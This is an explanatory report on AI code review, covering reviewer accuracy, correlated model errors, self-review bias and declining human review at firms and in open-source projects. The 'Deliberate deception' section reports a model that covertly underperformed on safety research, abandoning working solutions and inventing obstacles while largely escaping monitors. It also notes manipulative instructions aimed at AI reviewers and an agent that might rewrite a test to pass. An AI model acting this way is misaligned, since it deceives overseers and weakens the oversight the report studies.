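AI reviewers do worse on private company code. Yang and colleagues tested four leading models on 800 pull requests from two very large industrial codebases, and performance was up to 25.5% lower than on open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the industrial code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but that difference explained just a fifth of the drop. The researchers suspect that much of the rest occurred because the models lacked business and technical knowledge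 that wasn't in their training data.

Giving an AI reviewer more context can help. When Atlassian, the maker of Jira, gave its reviewer more information about each pull request, the share of comments that authors acted on rose from 45.9% to 59.3%, though the comparison covered only 34 reviews.

Agents could settle some doubts by running the program, but they ran code in only 8% of their steps and read or searched in 75%. When Opus 5 ran experiments, it found bugs that other models missed. In one case, it installed development tools and built a small test project to prove that the finished program would lack a file it needed.

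A wrong description can mislead every model at once. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition didn't do what the description and a code comment said it should, and all the models approved the change. If the shop's programmer had written "all callers updated" in her pull request, an AI reviewer might have accepted the claim.

AI reviewers also miss a much larger share of the issues in large changes. On Martian's live pull requests, recall fell from 59.9% for changes of up to 50 lines to 26.0% for those of 1,000 lines or more, while precision fell only from 66.9% to 56.7%. This suggests that Anthropic's agents, which reported fewer findings per line on large changes, were probably missing more of the issues in them.

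Human reviewers are still better at judging design and maintainability. In CRBugBench, they had 2.7 times the odds of AI reviewers of catching a maintainability problem, but less than half the odds of catching a severe bug. A reviewer needs to know where a project is heading to see that a working change will make the next one harder, and the diff contains very little of that information.

The gap between human and AI reviewers is widest for instruction files such as AGENTS.md. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that Claude raised 3.2% of the problems that people had flagged in such files, and the open-source agent OpenCode raised 3.9%. The AI sometimes praised the mistake. In one Microsoft Azure project, a human reviewer objected that the instructions referred to a folder that did not exist, but OpenCode listed the same passage as correct.

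People and AI reviewers catch more together than either does alone. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in CRBugBench, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the half they missed, which brings the total to 82.1%. But that total holds only if people review as carefully alongside AI as they did without it.

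## When the same AI writes and reviews the code

In a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey, and the review vendor CodeRabbit sponsored it.

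The answers are consistent with the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton measured. Some 45% of respondents said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 67% said pull requests had grown. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written code as thoroughly as human-written code.

Agents are rarely the only reviewers, since 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before the merge. But 58% said they understood the intent of that code and not every detail. 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags, which catches false alarms but not bugs the AI missed.

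Suppose the online shop's programmer had asked an agent to change the price function, and the agent had overlooked the invoicing program. If the same agent then reviewed the change, it might overlook the invoicing program again.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second review

If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same bugs, together they still miss 30%, and the company pays for a second review that catches no additional bugs.

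Real pairs usually fall between these extremes. Their misses have a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. When each reviewer misses a share *m* of the bugs, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%.

| Correlation | Missed by both, out of 1,000 bugs | Extra bugs the second reviewer catches |
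|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 195 | 105 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the value of the second review.

The share of bugs a reviewer misses also depends on who wrote the code, because the only bugs left to find are the ones the author failed to avoid. If the same model wrote the code, it tends to overlook those kinds of bugs, so it may miss more than its usual 30%.

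### How often models fail together

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. In the new version, AI agents wrote the program, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

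One geometry mistake caused most of the shared failures. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but that isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them can be enormous. A reviewer with the same misconception would not notice the error.

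Changing the agent tool helped only slightly. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools.

The problem also occurs outside geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was 72%. Failures overlapped less between programs by different models than between programs by the same model, but were still far from independent.

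More capable models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Outside coding, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. These figures describe errors in predicted probabilities, so they can't be used directly in the formula for missed bugs.

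There is less evidence on reviewing than on writing. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude and three models from other companies review 30 short pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Only ten of the pieces were code; the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of the errors they found, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Song's counts for one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review give a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. At that correlation, 15.5% of bugs in the worked example would get past both reviewers.

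### Whether models favour their own code

A model might also review code less critically because it wrote that code. This is hard to test, because a model that prefers its own answer may have given the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to earlier studies, noting that a strong model could correctly prefer its own work to a weak model's every time.

Models are bad at recognising their own code, according to Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) in *Style, Not Self*. They showed five models solutions to programming problems, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written them. Balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most seemed to favour the longer, better documented one. DeepSeek, which writes short programs, was right only about 30% of the time because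 it kept choosing other models' solutions.

Barkhordar and Thapa found one clear case of self-preference, in Claude Haiku. It disappeared after they removed comments and type labels and gave local variables neutral names, without changing how the programs worked. The bias apparently depended on the code's style rather than on who wrote it. If so, a reviewer model from another company with the same stylistic bias would be just as lenient.

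Whether a model reviews code in the same conversation that produced it has a larger effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or directly after producing them. The models were often more generous when they had just produced the work, especially if the code was incorrect. In a new conversation, they rated a correct patch above an incorrect one in about 99% of comparisons, but this fell to 89% when they rated a patch in the same response that produced it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch in the conversation that produced it as in a new one.

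Explicitly telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, so hiding the author's name from an AI reviewer is unlikely to help much. Letting the model reason more also did not reliably remove the bias.

### A new conversation or new instructions

The obvious remedy for this bias is to start the review in a new conversation (a fresh context) that doesn't include the exchange that produced the code. This takes almost no extra effort, and Anthropic's Claude Code team does it.

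Song's results are less encouraging. Claude's average F1 was 28.6% in a fresh context and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies are compatible, because Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge their own work, while Song's reviewers searched for errors planted in separate sessions rather than mistakes of their own. A fresh context probably makes a model judge the faults it detects more harshly, but it can't add missing knowledge. A model that confuses the two kinds of circle will still confuse them in a new conversation.

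Varying the instructions seems to do even less to make failures independent. Nogueira and colleagues compared a plain request for a program with one that asked the model to reason step by step and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Programs written under different instructions failed together almost as often as programs written under the same instructions.

Instructions can still change what a reviewer reports, as the comprehensive prompt did in the test by Yang and colleagues. A company should therefore try a better prompt before it pays for more agents, but it shouldn't count reviews from five differently worded prompts as independent.

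### A different model or a better one

A review model from another company has different training, and some evidence suggests that this helps. In Song's experiment, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

Much of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Its single review in this comparison found 42.7%, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came within about four percentage points of the mixed pair, a gap that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. On the ten pieces of code, Claude in a fresh context had the highest F1 of the main conditions, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4.

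In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer who writes as paddo describes sending code changes from everyday work to Codex, Grok or Gemini after Claude had reviewed them. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude had missed. In one case, a payment timeout could make the system count a refund twice. About one in four of the second model's findings were wrong.

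Some of these bugs were new, because paddo had changed the code between reviews. One large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Claude also decided which findings were real, so it may have rejected correct ones that it didn't understand. Above all, paddo gives no comparison with a second Claude review of the same changes, so the figures don't show how many of the bugs Claude would have found on another try.

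The case against mixing models is that one strong reviewer may catch more bugs than two different but weaker ones. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of bugs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same bug 16% of the time, so the pair does better than a single reviewer that misses 20%. But at a correlation of 0.31, as in Song's data, the pair misses more than 23% and does worse than the single reviewer. The pair loses its advantage once the correlation reaches about 0.17.

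In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Correct at the end |
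|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | – | – | 71.6% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | none | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

Claude alone did best, and at 23 cents a task it cost about half as much as Codex with Claude reviewing, which cost 44 cents. Self-review was useful, since Codex repaired nearly two thirds of its own failures. Codex and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten failures, so a different reviewer had no advantage there. Codex did worse overall because it broke 13 programs that already worked.

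That damage is partly due to the rules of the test. In an ordinary pull request, the author can ignore a reviewer's false finding. But some authors may use agents that act on every comment without checking it, and a weak reviewer could then do the same harm.

Nogueira and colleagues had sets of five programs vote on each answer. Sets from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% for sets from a single model. But the single-model sets were fully correct more often, 94% of the time compared with 91%, presumably because stronger models supplied more of them.

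Ron and colleagues found that groups of three programs averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and the other two programs in any group could outvote it. Using different models is therefore good protection for a company that can't tell which of its models is the bad one, but it helps less if the company already knows which is best.

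A company should therefore choose the strongest reviewer it can afford, even if the same model wrote the code, and add a second one only if it is about as good. The gain will probably be modest, given the mixed results that GitHub and Yang et al. got from combining models. A company can measure the gain in its own pull requests by counting the real bugs that the second reviewer finds and the first one missed.

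### Tests that run the code

Running a program can expose a mistake that every reviewer misses. A test that ordered a $20 item from the shop and checked that the invoice came to $20 would have failed on the price change, even if no reviewer had thought of the invoicing program.

The test works because somebody determined the right answer independently of the change. A reviewer that writes its own tests may build its misunderstanding into them. An agent using the wrong circle would also use it to calculate the expected answer, and the test would pass despite the error.

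In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much the ability to run tests helps an AI reviewer. They had Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 patches (proposed fixes) that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewer could write and run its own tests but could not see the stricter ones.

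At its low effort setting, Opus accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches. At high effort it accepted 25, or 45%. It rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting. The average cost of a review rose from 4 cents at low effort to 12 cents at high effort, but nearly all of the improvement came between low and medium effort. When the researchers repeated 20 of the high-effort reviews, every verdict was the same, so asking the same reviewer again would have added cost without any benefit.

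When the model relied on its memory of Django's official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the other reviews. Harder patches may explain part of that difference. An AI reviewer has less to remember about a company's private code, but it could make a similar mistake by recognising a familiar problem and approving the usual solution without checking the details.

The stricter tests were much better at exposing these patches because the researchers had used those tests to select most of them. Across 39 coding agents, the stricter tests rejected 18.6% of the patches that had passed the original tests. But tests can also be too strict. The researchers had Opus 5.5 itself, in a separate role, compare the failing tests with the original problem reports. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, it judged that the report did not require what the test checked. The reviewer's decision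 to accept some of these patches may therefore have been reasonable, though Opus 5.5 is a weak judge of that because it shares the reviewer's blind spots.

Tests are most useful when their expected results come from a customer requirement, a past outage or the behaviour of the previous version. Teams should also watch for changes to those results. An agent that writes a faulty price function might change the invoice test to expect the wrong total, $2,000, and a reviewer that makes the same mistake would approve the edit.

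### Deliberate deception

The mistakes discussed so far can happen without anyone intending them, but a change can also contain text meant to mislead an AI reviewer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that leading or adversarial instructions can manipulate a model's behaviour.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research into making AI more capable. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An earlier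 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of task.

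## Whether human reviewers are reading less: Microsoft and open-source projects

Many developers say they review code less thoroughly than they would like. In a survey that Newman and colleagues ran at a large software company in the summer of 2026, 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said less often. Records from another company show that the number of changes has tripled, but a typical reviewer comments on about as many as before.

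Human oversight of code can weaken when nobody reads a change before the merge, or when someone approves it after a glance, which programmers call rubber-stamping. It can also weaken when people check every change properly but lose track of how the system fits together. At the online shop, a colleague who approved the price change just because its tests passed would be rubber-stamping. If she read the diff carefully but the invoicing team never learned that prices were now in cents, that team would understand its own system less well, and its next change would be riskier.

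### What developers at Microsoft report

Newman and colleagues do not name the company they studied, but three of the four work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research there as an intern. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them with very heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The survey ran from 29 July to 21 August and received 2,590 usable responses, from 9% of the people invited. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so most of the before-and-after figures come from about 240 to 320 people.

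| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors who cannot explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20% | 47% |

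The remaining respondents reported no change. The problems are common as well as growing: 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 24% said that at least half the time they met authors who could not explain a change. One interviewee had asked authors about their code and been told, "AI just did this and I left it like that".

Reviewers can also no longer rely on an author's track record. They used to read less closely when the author's code usually worked, but one interviewee said every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get, because a good programmer may not have read what the agent wrote.

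Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. The shift could be beneficial, since people are better than AI reviewers at judging design. The interviews suggest that some developers made it because they trust AI to catch small faults, and others because they no longer have time to look for them. Both groups could agree with the survey statement, so the 71% figure doesn't show how many reviewers chose the shift and how many had no alternative.

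The interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and that the same mistakes kept recurring, but survey respondents more often said these problems had decreased than increased. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads may encounter these problems more often.

### Why AI review did not lighten the load

Of all respondents at the company, 82% had used AI to review code, and most of those used it for at least half of their reviews. On quality, 78% said AI had improved their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. On speed, 68% said AI had made them faster at reviewing and 11% said it had made them slower.

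Yet Newman and colleagues found that none of their four measures of AI review use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up. These measures included how often a developer reviewed with AI and how often AI comments appeared on the pull requests they reviewed. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

The researchers think overload leads people to adopt AI review, rather than AI review causing the overload. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that code reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose AI review saves an hour a week, and developers with ten hours of weekly reviewing adopt it while those with six do not. The users then spend nine hours on review and the others spend six. A survey would link AI use with a heavier load, even though AI review had saved every user an hour.

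Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, and 93% had seen a review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. The survey can therefore compare heavy users with light ones, but can't show how the company would cope without AI review. The two sets of answers are also compatible. For example, if AI makes each review 20% shorter but the number of pull requests rises by 50%, reviewers have 20% more work. The survey is good evidence that AI review doesn't solve the volume problem by itself, but not that it fails to help.

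A study of GitHub Copilot's reviewer had a better comparison group. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared open-source maintainers before and after they got the AI reviewer, using maintainers who did not have it yet as controls. Maintainers with the reviewer dealt with about 14% more comments on each pull request and 10% more pull requests, or about 25% more comments in total. People also opened substantially more pull requests in the first month. Perhaps contributors submit more when they expect a quick response, which would mean that the AI reviewer creates some of the work it was supposed to reduce.

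AI review also brings a risk of automation complacency, the tendency to watch an automated system less closely because it usually works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes earlier research showing that people do this more when they are busy with other tasks, so overloaded reviewers are probably the most vulnerable. In the Microsoft survey, 54% said that at least half the time, AI comments missed important issues, and 46% said that at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents had found ways to make AI comments more accurate and less wordy, but Newman and colleagues report no helpful strategy for overreliance.

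### Changes that nobody reads

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. These show what people did, not just whether they felt they were reading less, as a survey would. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

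The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

The totals do not show a collapse in human review, although the percentages alone might suggest one. The table below combines the percentages with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

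| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | about 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without commenting. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, so most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review.

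A reviewer who approves a change silently may still have read the code. Good changes may need no comment, an AI reviewer may have already raised the problems, and half of the company's pull requests received silent approvals even before the goal. The nine-fold rise in changes that no person reviewed is stronger evidence that people are reading less. Late in the study, the company began deliberately sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

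The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period, so quality did not suddenly collapse. The researchers caution that reverts miss many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain.

Skipped review is also common in open-source projects. The public dataset *AIDev* covers pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. In its sample of popular repositories from December 2024 to July 2025, only 24.2% received a formal review, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), and 39.7% received a review or comment from any account other than the author's. The other 60% probably include some changes that a maintainer read and merged without leaving a review or comment. But the 39.7% may include some that only a bot commented on, since AI agents now regularly review open-source pull requests. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*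 (2026) found that these agents took part in 36% of pull requests on average, compared with 8% for earlier, simpler AI reviewers.

### Rising approval in open-source projects

Even when people do review agents' code, they may become more lenient with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to follow 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. These rates are low because GitHub also lets reviewers leave comments without approving a change or asking for revisions.

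The trend is clearer when the first tenth of people's reviews is compared with the last tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely after approving many harmless changes. The researchers favour the last explanation, called habituation, and think a growing workload made it worse. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely, so comments should not have fallen.

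But comments should fall as approvals rise, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve. The share of reviews that did not end in approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, a relative drop of 20%. If approvals came with no comments and other reviews had as many as before, comments would also fall by 20%, which is nearly all of the 22% decline. This calculation is rough because some approvals do come with comments, but it means the comment counts can't be used to tell whether reviewers are being careless or reading better code.

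Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the comments did not get worse. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed about 10,000 comments from the same group of reviewers. Later comments were as long as early ones, at about 17.5 words, and were about as likely to mention specific code or ask for an action.

Response times don't show whether reviewers are reading less, either. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that time could be waiting. There is also no measure of whether the agents' code got better. All the main agents received updates in 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. A project could find out whether people are reading less by planting known bugs in some pull requests, as Qodo did to test AI reviewers, and checking whether experienced reviewers miss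 more of them.

### Whether the agents are to blame

Reviews might have become more lenient even without agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 AIDev repositories before and after agents became active, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories with no active agents. The paper appeared at ESEM, a software engineering research conference.

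Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but reviews by the 228 control developers changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The clearest effect of the agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Developers also tested their code a little more thoroughly and put as much effort into coding as before. The longer descriptions fit the Microsoft survey, in which missing context was one of the few problems that had become less common.

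A comparison by Yu and colleagues suggests the opposite. In the repositories they studied, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose. If reviewers were simply becoming more lenient, both should have risen. However, developers may have been giving their easy tasks to agents and keeping the hard ones. Reviewers would then approve fewer human-written pull requests even if their standards hadn't changed. Awan's comparison avoids that problem because the control developers worked in other repositories.

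It has a different weakness, since a repository without visible agents may still contain code that developers generated with an AI assistant and submitted under their own names. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined open-source projects for AI research and development, could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. Yet the amount of code from regular contributors had risen by a median of 183% since early 2024, which suggests that AI use was much more common than the traces showed.

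In those projects, human comments per thousand lines of code fell on all kinds of pull requests. Pull requests without traces of AI once received more comments per thousand lines than the others, but ended up with about the same number. Part of this decline is due simply to the growth in code. If people submit 183% more code and reviewers write the same number of comments, the number per thousand lines falls by 65%. Reviewers' attention may have stayed roughly constant while the code multiplied, as at the company that He and colleagues studied.

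AI could therefore be partly responsible for the wider trend that Awan found. A busy reviewer with twice as much to read may hurry through all of it, whoever wrote it. Awan's study is good evidence that visible agents in a project don't make its reviewers unusually careless, but it can't rule out that AI has made reviewers everywhere read less closely. The AIDev data also ends in July 2025, before the agents that now open more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests, so the pattern may have changed since.

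### How reviews can get slower and shallower at once

At the 655 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, approvals took 56.1% longer after the firms began using agents, and reviewers asked for more changes. Both findings suggest closer review, but they don't rule out rubber-stamping, because an average can rise when some changes get a long, careful review even if many others get hardly any.

He and colleagues found both at the same company. After the chief technology officer set the goal, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others of similar size to go from first human review to merge, and they drew 9% more human comments. The share of all pull requests with any written human comment nearly halved. Among changes that did get such a comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 at its peak and still about 73 in 2026. The company's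 overall times recovered sooner because more and more changes bypassed the queue, so the overall figure alone could wrongly suggest that reviewers had caught up.

Incentives also differ between companies and open-source projects. A company's reviewer may have to answer for an outage, and company rules may require an approval before every merge. Volunteers on an open-source project can ignore a pull request for weeks, or merge it without a formal review. Incentives vary among companies too. One firm in the Harvard study responded to outages by requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code, while the company that He and colleagues studied counted merged pull requests, which rewards quick approval. An interviewee at Microsoft said that colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

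Time is also a poor measure of care. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones carried the label. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex 25-line passage.

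They did not read it in finer detail, though. The length of the jumps a reader's eyes make between resting points shows whether the person is reading line by line or skimming, and the label did not change it. Many participants still said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly. Developers' own accounts, including those in the Microsoft survey, may therefore overstate or understate how carefully they review.

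The experiment also suggests that AI authorship alone doesn't make people careless. The reviewers had up to ten minutes for each file, no queue, and a camera tracking their eyes, and they gave AI-labelled code more attention. Pressure to review a lot of code seems a likelier cause of shallow reading at work. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score whether reviewers found them, so nobody knows whether the extra seconds helped.

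### Losing track of the code

Even a team that reads every change carefully can learn less from its reviews than it used to. In the Microsoft survey, 62% of respondents agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, and 28% disagreed.

Part of the reason is that reviewers are often no longer talking to a person. An author may paste a reviewer's comment into an agent and send back whatever it produces. One interviewee, who used to see reviews as a way to train engineers, said "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs". The agent may not remember the lesson, so the reviewer can see the same mistake again a month later.

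Some reviewers have stopped trying to teach when a pull request looks like unedited AI output. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 12 respondents (6%) described giving shorter, checklist-like feedback in such cases. One of them still helped newcomers, but first asked them to show that they understood their own change. The true share may be higher, since the count includes only people who raised the subject in their own words.

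The evidence is less clear on how well developers understand the code. In the Microsoft survey, 43% said that review had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase and 38% disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance. Some interviewees were reluctant to automate their reviews fully because they found out what was happening in the product by reading other people's changes. Others said they no longer had time for this. In the LeadDev survey, only about a quarter of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written code as well as human-written code.

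Writing code used to be another way to learn it. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an experiment, reported by Anthropic in January 2026, in which engineers worked with an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help were not significantly faster, and the results suggested that relying too much on AI may make it harder to develop coding skills. If authors learn less from writing code and reviewers learn less from reading it, a team may end up with code that nobody knows well.

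This would eventually make the review bottleneck worse. At the firms in the Harvard study, people who already knew the code did most of the reviews, and there would be fewer such people. The shop would get little warning from reverts and bug reports. It might discover the problem only when its invoicing program failed and the one person who understood the program had left.

### The remedies reviewers prefer

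Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to the review process they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The favourite was expecting authors to review their own pull requests, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to review them.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Ranked it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
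| The team documents unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |

This ranking favours common remedies, since people were unlikely to recommend one they had never seen. Training looks much better after accounting for this, as roughly five in six of those who had come across it put it in their top two, compared with about two thirds for self-review and one third for extra people or hours. These are still opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any remedy reduced delays or bugs.

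Self-review is popular because it returns work to the person who created it. An author who has to deal with the AI reviewer's findings will remove many simple faults before a colleague sees the code, and may learn enough to explain the change. But an author can also tell an agent to fix everything and never look at the result. One engineering manager in the study asks the whole team to run a review agent before opening a pull request, then uses AI to check whether they did. This check doesn't show whether the author understood the agent's findings.

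Asking authors to explain their intent makes it harder for them to submit a change they don't understand. It also gives the reviewer something to check the code against. In the eye-tracking experiment, the labels on the supposedly AI-generated code included the prompt behind it, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Some treated the prompt as a list of requirements and looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. At the shop, the prompt "return prices in cents" would not have mentioned invoices, but it might have led a reviewer to ask which other programs still expected dollars.

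## Dropping or keeping mandatory human approval: Vercel, Intercom, StrongDM, Debian and OWASP

Some companies have responded to the backlog by no longer requiring a person to approve every change. Vercel, which hosts websites, lets more than half of the pull requests in its largest codebase merge without human review. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, does the same for about a fifth, and a team at the security company StrongDM forbids human review of its code. By contrast, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, says a developer should approve all AI-generated code before it is merged. The volunteers who build the Debian operating system voted for a milder rule that contributors should review what their AI tools produce.

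Many changes also skip human review without any published policy. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents on GitHub, looked at 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026 and found no human reviewer on 54.5% of them. The pull requests came from projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

### Vercel's risk labels

Vercel's largest codebase contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. A person used to approve every one, and the average wait from ready-for-review to merge was 29 hours, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Vercel found that over half of those approvals came without comments and that 18% took reviewers less than five minutes.

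Vercel now has a Gemini model read each pull request's diff, title and description and label the request high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high risk and always go to a person. Styling, documentation, tests, reorganised code and features that are still switched off are low risk, and Vercel's agent approves them automatically. Cloudflare also sorts changes by risk, but uses the tiers to set how many agents read each one.

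The model assigns the label by judging how much harm a change could do, not whether the code is correct. Vercel describes no separate search for bugs before the approval. Each check costs about five cents, a quarter of what Cloudflare paid for its trivial tier. If the model mistook the online shop's price change for a harmless reorganisation, the change could merge without anyone looking for the invoice bug.

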